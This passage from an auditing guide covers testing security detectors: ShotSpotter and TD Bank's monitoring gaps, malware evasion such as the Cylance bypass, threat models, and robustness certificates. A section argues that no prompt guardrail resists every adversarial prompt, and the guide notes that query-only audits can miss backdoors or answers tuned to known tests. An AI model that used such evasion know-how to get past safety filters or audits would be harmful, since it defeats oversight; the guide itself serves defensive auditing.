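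The auditors recommended that the NYPD not renew the contract without a fuller evaluation. The NYPD disagreed, saying that losing the service could endanger the public and that part of the system's value is faster response. The auditors found that officers reached ShotSpotter alerts 1 minute 38 seconds sooner than emergency calls about outdoor shots, while the publicly claimed difference was 5 minutes. The NYPD said the real difference is larger because people hesitate before calling. Urgent Communications' *New York joins cities questioning ShotSpotter costs, benefits* reports the company's position that the audit used the wrong metrics. Faster response is a real benefit, but it doesn't show that the alerts are accurate, and the contract included no measure of speed or false alarms. In *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, the New York City Comptroller later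 rejected an extension on procurement grounds and repeated that the contract had no penalty for false alerts.

### Audits since 2025

The older American audits relied on signature lists and police records. The National Physical Laboratory's 2025 test of British police face searches was more direct because it used searches with known answers. In 2026, police inspectors looked at how investigators handled the matches.

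The evidence still seems weakest on misses in live use. The laboratory used mostly sharp photos, so its results do not show how often a search with a blurred security-camera image misses someone who is in the database.

### Whether every input reaches the detector

A detector misses attacks in traffic it never receives. DHS reported that EINSTEIN monitored 88.5% of the traffic of 23 agencies in 2014, but four of the five agencies in the 2016 audit were not sending it all their traffic. By 2018, officials at 13 of the 23 agencies told GAO that some of their external traffic bypassed the system, and one agency reported a share of 20%. The causes included seldom-used backup lines and direct connections to business partners.

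TD Bank's American business had a far larger gap in its monitoring for money laundering. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*, the business did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, from January 2018 to April 2024. The International Compliance Association's *The high price of negligence* puts the share at 74% by value, so the unmonitored transactions were smaller on average. If laundering had been spread evenly across all transactions, a perfect model applied to the other 8% would have caught 8% of it.

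FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), from the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, explains why the gap lasted. In 2008 TD installed its vendor's standard detection rules without considering whether they suited its products. The system lacked the codes needed to monitor 98% of domestic transfers on the ACH network, which carries wages and bill payments. An internal review in 2017 reported this correctly, but later reviews listed ACH as covered because the system did monitor some international ACH transfers. The mistake went uncorrected because TD never mapped or tested which types of transaction the system received. TD admitted the facts in its plea agreements with the Justice Department but neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's account.

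Other gaps were harder to see:

- In June 2023, 7.31% of outgoing international wires carried "US" as their country code, so rules about high-risk countries missed them.
- In 2011, managers "paused" a rule on large cash deposits by businesses. It stayed off for at least ten years.
- Payments through Zelle, a phone payment service, did reach some of the rules. But one rule needed $10,000 of incoming transfers within five business days, and Zelle limited a customer to $10,000 in 30 days. The bank expected fewer than ten alerts a month.

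To check coverage, the auditor needs a count of inputs from a source other than the detector, such as a bank's ledger or a mail server's log. If the ledger shows 1,000,000 domestic transfers in a day and the detector scored 20,000, then 980,000 went unscored. The auditor can then send one harmless test item of each type through the system and check whether each one gets a score. TD's monitoring used hand-written rules, but this check works the same way for a learned model.

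TD's executives eventually saw a comparison of this kind. From August 2023, they received at least four presentations comparing the old system with its planned replacement. One showed that the new system would cover $220 billion more in transactions each month. FinCEN found that the bank began to reduce the risk only after a regulator learned of the gaps.

### What happens to the alerts

If 500 alerts arrive each day and analysts clear 450, the queue grows by 1,000 every 20 working days. In 2018 TD had more than 70,000 alerts waiting, and it handled fewer than 60% within its own time limits. During its backlogs it was late filing more than 6,000 suspicious activity reports, which covered over $500 million. An average waiting time can hide a backlog if staff clear the easy new alerts first. The auditor should ask for the age of the oldest alerts and the number that staff closed without opening.

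A backlog also gives managers a reason to want fewer alerts. When TD's staff proposed updates to the list of high-risk countries, managers approved only those that would reduce the volume of false alarms or leave it unchanged. Staff could therefore remove countries but not add them. A later review found that adding every high-risk country to the rules on cash machines would raise the number of alerts by more than 250%. Managers can see the reduced workload from such decisions immediately, but they learn of the extra misses only if someone samples the inputs that raised no alert.

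Sampling achieves little if nobody acts on the results. In 2019, TD discovered that 1.6 million customers had never received a risk score. A small sample suggested that more than 200,000 of them might be high-risk. The committee responsible recommended no remedial work specific to this group, partly because such work would compete with other projects.

Analysts can also override a correct alert. TD's investigators closed alerts about a group of precious-metals companies when the other party's name contained a word such as "jewels", because they assumed that trade within one industry was normal. The group moved roughly $200 million in suspicious transactions through the bank.

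A second team can measure wrong closures by re-examining a random sample of closed alerts without seeing the first decision. Suppose the 300 hits in the sampling example came from 6,000 alerts, and analysts closed the other 5,700 as harmless. The second team checks 570 of those and finds 6 real threats, which implies about 60 in total. Adding the estimated 200 misses gives about 560 attacks. The model flagged 360 of them (64%), but the company acted on only 300 (54%). A better model would reduce the 200 misses, but reducing the 60 wrong closures requires more analysts or better training for them. Alerts that software closes automatically need the same re-examination.

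Fatigue is one likely cause of wrong closures. An analyst who sees eleven false alarms for every real threat comes to expect a false alarm. The auditor can plant known threats in the queue and compare how often analysts dismiss them early and late in a shift, or on quiet and busy days. Long runs of closures a few seconds apart, all with the same note, are also a sign of fatigue.

FinCEN criticises TD's auditors for checking whether controls over risk assessment existed but not whether staff used them properly. But in 2020 the bank's internal audit department reported that half of the mandatory reviews of detection rules had been outstanding for three years. A senior manager agreed that the system needed new rules, called the failure to develop them a "glaring risk", and cited budget constraints. An auditor should therefore find out what the organisation did about the last set of findings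 before testing a detector.

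## Testing against attackers who adapt

Planted threats and random samples show how a detector handles attacks that people have already written. But an attacker whose file gets blocked can change it and try again, and only one version has to get through. Suppose an attacker makes 100 variants of a malicious program, and the detector has an independent 95% chance of catching each one. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. Raising the detection rate to 99% would only lower that to 63%. These figures are too high for an attacker who guesses, because real variants tend to pass or fail together, but they may be too low for one who learns from each failure.

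A detection rate is an average over inputs the tester chose, so it doesn't show how the model performs against an attacker who picks the inputs it handles worst. Evasion means altering a malicious input so that the model passes it but it still does its harm. Auditors usually measure evasion by the attack success rate, the share of threats the detector catches in their original form but misses after a test attacker alters them.

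### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019 the Australian security firm Skylight found a weakness in Cylance's antivirus product, which used a neural network to classify programs. The product seemed to favour files associated with a certain video game. According to SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass*, the researchers added text from the game to 384 malicious files, and more than 83% of them then passed as harmless. An ordinary test set would not have revealed the weakness, because ordinary malware does not contain text from that game.

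Cylance replied that the bypass was not universal because it affected one component of the product in certain circumstances. That is a reason to report results for the model and the whole product separately, but it does not make the weakness minor. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, reports in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) that Cylance itself estimated the success rate at 50%. It also notes that the attacker did not have to rewrite the malware, so the bypass needed little skill. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, passed on the warning in *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019).

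Cylance released a patch within three days. It added checks for tampering, made the model detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features easiest to manipulate. CERT/CC expected the patch to stop the specific text Skylight had used, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left room for other tampering. An auditor who retested the patched product with the same 384 files would probably have passed it without learning whether a new attack of the same kind would work.

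### The attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget

A test plan has to describe the attacker the testers are imitating. This description, called a threat model, covers the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget. The goal might be to get malware past the detector, or to make it block a competitor's program. Knowledge covers what the attacker knows about the features and training data, and access covers whether they see only verdicts, see scores too, or have a copy of the model. The budget limits how many queries they can make, how much they can change the input, or how much time and money they can spend.

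*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) tested Android malware detectors against five attackers. Each could insert up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps into a malicious one, but they differed in what they knew.

| Test attacker | Knows the features | Sees scores | Has the model | Chooses additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind random | No | No | No | At random from 33,280 pieces |
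| Informed random | Yes | No | No | At random from pieces the detector can notice |
| Two query-based attackers | Yes | Yes | No | By watching how the score changes |
| Full-access attacker | Yes | Yes | Yes | By calculating which piece lowers the score most |

Comparing the rows helps an auditor interpret a result. If the blind attacker does almost as well as the one with full access, the detector does little to stop any attacker. If only the full-access attacker succeeds, the detector's security depends partly on keeping the model secret, and the auditor should check how well the organisation does that.

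### Keeping the malicious input working

A test attack counts only if the altered input would still do harm. Herzog and colleagues use four constraints from earlier research: the attacker must be able to make the change, the program must behave as before, the result must look plausible, and the change must survive any cleaning before classification, such as the removal of unused code. Testers can check that a program behaves as before by running the altered version in isolation. Similarly, an altered phishing message must still be able to deceive a reader, and an altered prompt must still get the forbidden answer from the model behind the filter.

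Results can differ greatly depending on whether testers apply these constraints. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, attacked a Windows malware detector that turns each program into an image and classifies the image. An attacker with full access, who could slightly change every pixel, succeeded 100% of the time, but a changed image may not correspond to any program that runs. A second attacker, who could only query the detector and had to alter real programs without breaking them or making them more than 5% larger, succeeded 13% of the time.

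The 100% is an upper bound for changes of that size, and the 13% is the result of one particular attack. When the researchers ran the second attack on another detector, it succeeded more than 90% of the time, so the low figure was not due to a broken tool. The attack on working programs is more relevant to a buyer worried about ordinary criminals. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) cites a similar criticism that much network security research borrows its threat models from image recognition and ignores the rules that real traffic must obey.

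Li and colleagues then trained versions of the detector to resist each attack. Training on altered programs cut that attack's success rate to 3–5%, but the pixel attack still succeeded every time. Training on altered images did not reliably help against altered programs. A vendor's claim to have hardened its model is therefore of little use unless the vendor names the attack.

Comparing detectors also requires a common set of files. If each detector is tested only on the files it caught, a weak detector gets an easier test, because it caught only the obvious malware. Li and colleagues attacked only files that all nine of their models had caught. This made the comparison fair, but it left 54 to 541 files per test, all relatively easy to recognise, so the attacks probably succeeded less often than they would on malware in general.

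### Attacks tuned to the model

The easiest way to test robustness is to replay altered files that worked against another detector. A model can pass such a test simply because it differs from the one the attacks were made for. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) notes that a leading machine-learning conference accepted nine papers on defences in 2018, and that stronger attacks had defeated six of those defences months before the conference. Another 13 defences were defeated soon afterwards. Replayed attacks are a reasonable first step, but testers should then study the detector they are testing and design attacks for it.

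The failure of an attack, even a tuned one, is weak evidence of robustness. *Phantomware* (2026) shows formally that even if an altered version of a piece of malware would evade the detector, no finite number of search steps guarantees that an attack will find it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that flaws in the tests can create a false sense of security. An auditor can at least run the same attack on a model known to be weak, as Li and colleagues did. If it fails there too, the attack is ineffective, and its failure against the product is not evidence of robustness.

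### Success as a curve against budget

According to *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), earlier research found that testing at a single fixed budget can make a failed attack look like real robustness. Against the better of Li and colleagues' hardened models, for example, the pixel attack succeeded only 2–5% of the time when limited to changes of the size used in training. When the researchers allowed changes four times as large, it succeeded 70% of the time against one of these models, even at the loosest of the three thresholds they tested.

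The invented figures below show why a buyer should ask for results at several budgets.

| Queries allowed per file | Attacks that succeed on detector A | Attacks that succeed on detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 15% |
| 100 | 5% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 21% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 24% |

A test that stopped at 100 queries would favour detector A. That might be the right choice for a hosted service that blocks an account after 50 suspicious attempts. For antivirus software that attackers can query at home, detector B is much better. The auditor should set the pass mark at a query budget that fits the likely attackers, and test somewhat beyond it to see whether their success rate jumps soon after.

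### Query-only access and full access

The auditor also needs access to the detector, and vendors differ in how much they allow. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Tests it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | Test sets, manual attacks, attacks guided by queries, attacks copied from other models |
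| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as probabilities | Attacks guided by that information as well |
| White-box | The whole model | Attacks calculated from the model's internals, study of those internals, retraining experiments |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, internal test results | Checks on data and methods, tests aimed at known weak points |

Their main argument is that a model accepts far too many inputs for anyone to understand it from queries alone. Queries can show that a failure exists but cannot rule one out without further assumptions. Query-only testing is especially likely to miss a backdoor, where the model misbehaves only on a trigger that somebody planted in training. It also doesn't let auditors study a filter separately from the system around it. A developer who knows which queries are coming can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing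 the fault.

Full access also makes attacks stronger. In a neural network, the auditor can calculate how a small change to each part of the input would move the score, which an auditor limited to queries has to estimate from many attempts. For the detector that Herzog and colleagues designed, an attacker with the model could rank every possible addition exactly, using about a thousandth of the computation that the usual method for neural networks needs.

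Casper and colleagues' argument about AI systems in general does not fully apply to every security classifier. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* notes that models made of decision trees do not allow gradient calculation, so attacks on them must rely on queries. Full access still helps, because the auditor can run millions of queries on their own machine and see which features the trees use most.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more emphasis on what auditors can learn from queries. It treats query-only access as the minimum for an informative audit because it provides evidence of how the actual system behaves, works for any type of model, and carries fewer risks than stronger access. The paper leaves open when an audit needs more access. The two positions are therefore compatible, though a vendor could easily cite this paper to justify offering only query access.

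The usual objection to full access is that the model might leak, which could expose the developer's trade secrets and, if the model is a detector, let attackers practice evading it in private without limit. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any test through an interface without releasing the model, or bringing them to a secure site, as nuclear inspectors visit facilities. Contracts and legal duties of confidentiality already bind financial auditors who see sensitive records. The researchers acknowledge that designing a suitable interface is still an open problem, partly because some combinations of outputs would let an auditor reconstruct the model.

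The secrecy argument is strongest for a bank's fraud model, which runs on the bank's own servers. It is weak for software that runs on customers' computers, since a determined attacker can already reverse-engineer a copy. Full access also makes up for some of the auditor's disadvantage in time, since an auditor may have three weeks while attackers have as long as the product is on sale. The report should state how much access the vendor allowed, because "no successful attacks" is much weaker evidence after 500 queries than after a month with the model.

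### EXE-Bench

Published results for malware detectors are hard to compare because researchers train and attack their models in different ways. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) used the same dataset for 30 Windows malware detectors. It contained about 750,000 files from 2017 or earlier, with 80% for training and the rest split between validation and testing. One detector was Anderson and Roth's decision-tree model, which uses expert-designed features. Five were neural networks that work directly on a file's bytes. The other 24 were versions of four of those networks, modified to allow a mathematical guarantee of robustness.

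Each detector got four scores between 0 and 1:

- Release-time performance is the F1 score on the test files. The researchers set most thresholds to allow 1% false alarms.
- Performance over time is the F1 score on files from 2019 to 2022, weighted by the number of files in each period.
- Robustness is the detection rate on altered malware, averaged over attack budgets.
- Speed is e^(−t), where t is the average number of seconds per file on an ordinary processor. A detector that takes 0.14 seconds scores 0.87, and one that takes 3 seconds scores 0.05.

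To test robustness, the researchers took 5,000 malicious test files and altered them in three ways that keep a program working. One method overwrites a little-used part of the file header, another inserts new content, and the third adds content from harmless programs. Each attack could query a detector up to 500 times per file and used the results to improve its next attempts. The researchers also tried the altered files on the other detectors.

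They measured the budget as the number of bytes inserted, deleted or replaced, from small edits to several megabytes. If DR(ε) is the share of altered files still detected at budget ε, the robustness score is

R = (1 / ε_max) × ∫ DR(ε) dε

where the integral runs from 0 to the largest budget, ε_max. The overall score is the plain average of the four.

| Detector | Release | Over time | Robustness | Speed | Overall |
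|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmberGBDT (decision trees) | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| BBDnn (neural network) | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| BBDnnFDRS (certifiable) | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| MalConv (neural network) | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| NGramConv (neural network) | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| ResNet18 (image classifier) | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
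| BBDnnRsDel (certifiable) | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| BBDnnRS (certifiable) | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.47 |

EmberGBDT and MalConv both scored 0.99 on release-time performance, but 0.80 and 0.18 respectively on robustness. A buyer who saw only ordinary test results would have had no reason to prefer either. ResNet18 scored only slightly lower than them at release, but even the weakest attacks broke it.

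The overall ranking is less useful for an audit because strengths can offset weaknesses. MalConv still gets 0.67 overall because it is fast and accurate on unaltered files. The robustness score also obscures differences between models because it averages over budgets of up to several megabytes. EmberGBDT and BBDnn have almost the same robustness score, but BBDnn does better only after an attack has added a few megabytes. A company that expects small changes should compare the curves at small budgets.

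BBDnn's result may also overstate its robustness. The network reads only the first 100 kilobytes of a file, so much of the content that the attacks added probably fell outside the part it examines, as Ponte and colleagues acknowledge. An attack designed around this limit might do much better. Until someone tries one, the 0.79 only shows how the model performs against attacks that were not well suited to it.

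The results call for caution for other reasons too. None of the 5,000 files had its code compressed or encrypted to hide it, as much real malware does. The limit of 500 queries is low for antivirus software. The researchers had too little computing power to attack the 24 certifiable models directly, so they tested these only on files altered to fool other detectors. The conclusion that expert-designed features work best rests on a single model of that type. Many malware detectors must also keep false alarms below the benchmark's 1%, which requires a higher threshold. This generally makes evasion easier, because an altered file does not have to lower its score as far.

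None of this explains a gap as large as 0.80 to 0.18, since both models faced direct attacks with the same limits. But the benchmark tests research models trained on old data, so its scores should not serve as pass marks for commercial products.

### What a certificate of robustness guarantees

A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that the classifier's decision on a given input stays the same under every change within stated limits. Within those limits, it covers even attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which no test can do. It does not guarantee that the decision is right, so malware that the model wrongly passes can also have a certificate. This kind of certificate is calculated for one input and is unrelated to those that certification bodies issue.

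RS-Del, the method of Huang and colleagues, makes many copies of a file, deletes a random 99.5% or so of the bytes from each, and has the model vote on what is left. Suppose an attacker replaces r bytes of the file. The chance that a copy has lost all of the replaced bytes is 0.995^r. Those copies look the same as they would have without the attack, so the model votes the same way on them. The attacker can therefore lower the winning side's share of the vote by at most 1 − 0.995^r. If the original share was μ and a majority decides, the result cannot change as long as

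μ − (1 − 0.995^r) ≥ 0.5

The certificate holds up to r = 138 bytes for a unanimous vote (μ = 1) and up to 57 bytes for a 75% majority. Huang and colleagues prove that the same limits apply if the attacker also inserts or deletes bytes. Because the method estimates μ from a random sample of copies, the certificate holds with a stated high probability.

On one dataset, the median certified limit was 137 bytes, or about 0.06% of the file's size. For 91% of the test files, the decision was correct and no change of up to 128 bytes could alter it. Ordinary accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% for the same type of model without the method. Deleting 99.9% of the bytes raised the median limit to 688 bytes but reduced accuracy to 83.7%.

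These limits are small compared with the changes attackers make. Four of the six published attacks that Huang and colleagues tested changed far more bytes than the certificates cover, and some attacks in EXE-Bench added megabytes. Huang and colleagues still found that the method made the model harder to evade than the ordinary version for four of the six attacks, but their tests don't guarantee that protection.

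Certificates also differ in the kinds of change they cover, which *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) lists for several methods. Herzog and colleagues built their own detector, MalSets, so that adding content can never lower its score. The model keeps only the strongest signal of each type it finds in an app, and no signal can lower the score. An attacker therefore can't hide malicious code by adding harmless code, no matter how much. As the design implies, none of the five test attackers evaded it.

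That guarantee has no size limit, but it doesn't cover an attacker who removes or disguises the malicious features, which the researchers left out of scope. Such designs also weaken detection, because harmless features cannot count in an app's favour. An earlier detector of this type lost about 13% of its detection rate, though Herzog and colleagues report that MalSets avoids most of that loss.

Most of the certifiable models ranked low in EXE-Bench, in large part because they were slow. Those that vote on randomly altered copies ran the model 100 times per file, and most took about two seconds or more. When the researchers left speed out of the overall score, BBDnnRsDel rose from 22nd place to 4th. On robustness alone, BBDnnRS and BBDnnRsDel ranked third and fourth, behind the unmodified BBDnn. The researchers suggest that many of the pieces on which these models vote are filled with content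 from harmless programs, so the votes from those pieces outnumber the votes from the malicious part.

The benchmark did not check the certificates, because calculating them would have required about 4,000 altered copies of each file. Its results are consistent with the certificates being valid but covering only a small part of the changes the attacks made. If a vendor describes its model as "certified robust", the auditor should ask what kinds of change the certificate covers, how large those changes can be, and what share of correctly detected threats it applies to.

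### Filters that screen prompts

Prompt filters are harder to defend because people can phrase the same request in endless ways. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, NIST scientist Vassilev (2026) proves a limit on these filters by adapting Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which showed that no finite set of rules can prove every true mathematical statement. Vassilev uses "guardrail" to mean anything from cleaning training data to filtering a model's output.

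The proof first shows that there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, since putting a harmless sentence in front of one makes a longer one. Only finitely many computer programs are shorter than a given length n, so there are forbidden prompts that no program that short can print. Suppose a checker could prove that a particular prompt is one of these. A simple program could then search through all possible proofs until it found that one, and print the prompt. For large n, this program would be shorter than n, which is a contradiction. The checker therefore can't prove some truths about forbidden prompts. Vassilev concludes that no finite set of guardrails resists every adversarial prompt, and gives a second version for real systems, which limit prompt length.

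The statement the checker cannot prove is about program length, not harm, so applying the theorem to a working filter requires further interpretation. The conclusion also holds only if the filter lets ordinary prompts through, because nobody can get past a filter that blocks everything.

The proof does not show how to find a prompt that gets through, or how much effort that would take. The theorem is consistent with a filter that fails after ten attempts and with one that fails after ten million, a difference that matters greatly to a buyer. NIST describes the practical aim as making new bypasses require more resources than attackers have, through constant testing, regular updates, and preparation for the attacks that still succeed.

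*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under a standard type of cryptographic assumption, that for some models no filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model. Companies usually want a filter to be cheaper to run than the model it protects, so the result concerns a common design. But it shows only that such models and prompts can exist, so an auditor still has to measure how a particular filter performs.

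### Wording a pass

An audit report should not call a detector "secure against adversarial attack". For prompt filters, Vassilev says nobody can ever claim to be "robust against all adversarial prompt attacks". For other detectors, a certificate can support a general claim within its limits, but a test supports a claim only about the attacks the testers tried.

An auditor might justify a pass this way: "Testers had full access to model version 4.2, set to the threshold used in production. For each file, they could make up to 10,000 queries and add up to one megabyte, but the program had to keep working. Of 300 files the model had originally detected, they got 12 (4%) past it, below the agreed maximum of 10%." The report would also name the classes of attack and give the success rate under tighter limits.

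Of the 300 files, 12 (4%) got through, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 7%, which is below the agreed maximum. That interval accounts for chance in the choice of files but not for a more skilful attacker, who might get 30% of them through with the same budget. The 4% is therefore better read as a minimum for what attackers with this access and budget could achieve. If no files had got through, the report should say only that the testers found no successful attack, since one might still exist.

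A pass should apply only to the version tested, because retraining can make a model more or less robust. If the vendor fixes a weakness that the testers found, the testers should then attack the new version, with time to adapt their attacks to the fix.

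## Reviewing how performance changes over time

A detector can get worse even if nobody changes it, because the inputs change. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained seven kinds of Android malware detector and did not update them. The detectors' average F1 score, which combines precision and the detection rate, was 0.80 in the first month but 0.27 over three years. An audit result therefore goes out of date, and a drift review examines how quickly and why.

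### Four causes of decline

New threats are the most obvious cause of changes in performance. In the Windows malware that Li and colleagues collected during 2024, between 27% and 50% of each month's families had not appeared the month before.

Harmless software changes too. A new version of a video-call app might request permissions that only spyware used to request, which would raise the false alarm rate even if attackers had done nothing new. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) warns of the same effect in network monitoring when ordinary traffic changes.

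A third cause is a change in the mix of threats and harmless inputs. Suppose a detector catches 95% of malware and flags 1% of harmless files. If malware falls from 10% of all files to 2%, precision drops from 91% to 66%, even though the detection and false positive rates stay the same.

Finally, attackers react to the detector. According to *DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025), malware adapts to look more like harmless software, while harmless apps change because their developers add features.

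Statisticians distinguish between changes in the inputs, in the share of threats, and in which inputs count as threats. *ADAPT* (2025) notes that security researchers commonly call all of these concept drift. The distinction is worth keeping in an audit because each cause needs a different remedy.

| Cause | What usually changes | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| New threats | Detection rate falls | Train on recent threats, perhaps with new features |
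| New harmless software or behaviour | False alarm rate rises | Train on recent harmless inputs |
| Changed mix | Precision changes, both rates hold | Review the threshold and staffing |
| Attackers reacting | Detection rate falls on threats the model used to catch | Test and harden against the new evasion |

*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) points out that drift with different causes can look the same in the data. The auditor can still narrow down the causes, starting by rerunning an old test set. If the scores on the same files have changed, somebody has altered the model, the feature code or a setting, and the problem is not drift. Next, the auditor calculates the detection rate and the false alarm rate for each month, and recalculates precision with a constant share of threats. Finally, the auditor sorts the missed threats into new families and variants of old ones. A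 jump in missed variants soon after a release suggests that attackers are testing their files against the product, although routine updates to the malware could look similar.

### Three rules for a fair test over time

The formula for the F1 score is:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

For example, F1 is 0.72 when precision is 90% and the detection rate is 60%. F1 depends on the share of threats because precision does. It falls from 0.93 to 0.78 in the example of the changed mix.

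Researchers often measure F1 by cross-validation. They split their samples at random into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) cross-validated a well-known detector on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016 and got an F1 of 0.91. When they trained the same kind of detector on the 2014 apps and tested it on those from the next two years, they got 0.58. The random split had put relatives of the test malware into the training set, including some newer than the malware being tested.

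They propose three rules for a fair test:

1. Every training sample must be older than every test sample.
2. In each test period, the harmless and malicious samples must come from the same stretch of time. If the malware is from 2014 and the harmless apps are from 2016, a model can do well just by recognising Android functions that did not exist in 2014.
3. The share of threats in the test must be realistic.

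Breaking the third rule can greatly change a result. The researchers trained a second detector on data that was 90% malware. Its F1 was 0.30 when malware made up 10% of the test apps and 0.96 when it made up 90%. The model and the test malware were the same both times, and the researchers raised the malware share only by removing harmless apps. They chose 10% as a rough average of estimates for Android that ranged from 6% to 18.8%. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), the extended version of the study, warns against treating 10% as a universal figure. An auditor should use the share in the organisation's own traffic. If that is 1 in 10,000, measuring the two error rates separately and calculating F1 for that share is easier than collecting a test set with that mix.

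The rules can also change which detector looks best. The second detector had the highest published score, 0.99, but came last in the fair test with 0.32. A neural network came first with 0.64. Kan and colleagues then repeated the comparison on 259,230 apps with four years of testing instead of two. The neural network fell to 0.36, below the older detector, which went from 0.58 to 0.47. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, describes similar contradictions among studies of intrusion detectors and thinks differences in test design explain them better than the algorithms do. A buyer who expects to run a model for a year without retraining should therefore ask for a test that covers a year.

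These results are for Android. Kan and colleagues found less drift in Windows programs and PDF files, and Joyce and colleagues' classifier held up well for 12 weeks, so the auditor has to measure the rate of decline for each product.

The length of each test period also matters. Pendlebury and colleagues used one-month periods, most of which had more than 1,000 apps and so roughly 100 malicious ones. If a detector catches 80 of 100 malicious apps, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 71% to 87%. A drop of five percentage points from one month to the next could easily be due to chance, so the auditor should look for a trend over several months or use longer periods.

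### Two ways to score a decline

Pendlebury and colleagues summarise a series of monthly or quarterly scores as the area under time (AUT). If f₁ to f_N are the F1 scores in N periods, then

AUT = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ (f_k + f_{k+1}) / 2

where the sum runs over each pair of neighbouring periods. Suppose a detector scores 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 in four quarters. The averages of neighbouring quarters are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, and the mean of those three is 0.80.

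AUT averages over pairs of adjacent periods. The first and last periods belong to only one pair each, so they count half as much as the others. A detector that scores 0.95 for three quarters and 0.35 in the fourth has an AUT of 0.85, although the plain average of its scores is 0.80. AUT also doesn't show whether performance is rising or falling. A detector that rose steadily from 0.65 to 0.95 would have the same AUT of 0.80 as one that fell steadily from 0.95 to 0.65, but a buyer would much prefer the one that rose.

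Ponte and colleagues object that AUT ignores how many samples are behind each score. In their example, a detector scores 0 in a period with 2 samples and 0.8 in one with 100. Its AUT is 0.4, so two files are enough to halve its score. They instead weight each period's F1 by its share of the samples, which gives 0.78. If the four quarters above had 100, 100, 100 and 700 samples, the weighted score would be

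0.1 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.71

The weighted score is right when the sample counts reflect real traffic and the auditor wants to know how well the detector did on the average file. If 70% of the year's files arrived in the last quarter, most users experienced the performance that the 0.65 measures. AUT is right when every period matters equally and each has enough samples for a reliable score. It is also better when the counts only reflect how somebody collected the data.

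That caution applies to Ponte and colleagues' test. Their files cover ten four-month periods from January 2019 to April 2022, but about 43% of the files fall in the last period, when the compilers were collecting the data. Much of that concentration probably comes from the compilers' schedule rather than a surge in the number of programs people were using. The weighted score therefore depends heavily on early 2022. Merging small periods before calculating AUT would have been another way to deal with unreliable scores.

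Neither number should replace the series. The scores of the six best detectors in that test went up and down rather than declining steadily, which Ponte and colleagues attribute to small samples and possibly false dates.

### Why samples are hard to date

The organisation's own logs reliably record the time of each email, payment and login. Files are harder to date because a program may circulate for months before anyone collects it, and its author can falsify its creation date.

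A Windows program contains a timestamp meant to show when its author compiled it, but the author can change it to anything. Ponte and colleagues found some files dated to the zero point of the computer's clock and others dated in the future. They discarded implausible dates and, judging by their published counts, used about 43,500 of the dataset's 125,921 files to test performance over time.

They also tried VirusTotal, which records when somebody first submitted a file, but it had only 33% of the files. Few of those had a "first seen" date, the field that earlier work recommends. The paper's text gives the share as 7%, while the counts in its table give about 16%. All the files found there had a date of first submission, but for 45% of them that date was later than the day the dataset's compilers had collected the file. These dates were certainly too late, since the files already existed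 when they were collected. The researchers went back to the timestamps and acknowledged that some are probably forged.

Wrong dates usually make a detector look more durable than it is. A new file with an old date may end up in the training set, which lets the model learn from data that came after the training period, while an old file with a new date makes the later test periods easier.

Missing dates also limit what a test can measure. Li and colleagues had no collection dates for their harmless Windows programs, so they assumed that harmless software did not change and divided the programs at random between the periods. Their results can show how new malware affects a detector, but not how new harmless software affects its false alarms.

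The auditor should date files that reached the live system by their first arrival in the organisation's logs. For other files, the auditor can compare at least two sources for the date and count the contradictions, such as a compilation date later than the collection date. If 10% of the sampled files have impossible dates, others probably have dates that are wrong but plausible.

### Monitors that compare inputs

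A drift monitor is software that warns when a detector's inputs or performance may have changed. The kind that takes the least effort only compares recent inputs with older ones, so it needs no labels.

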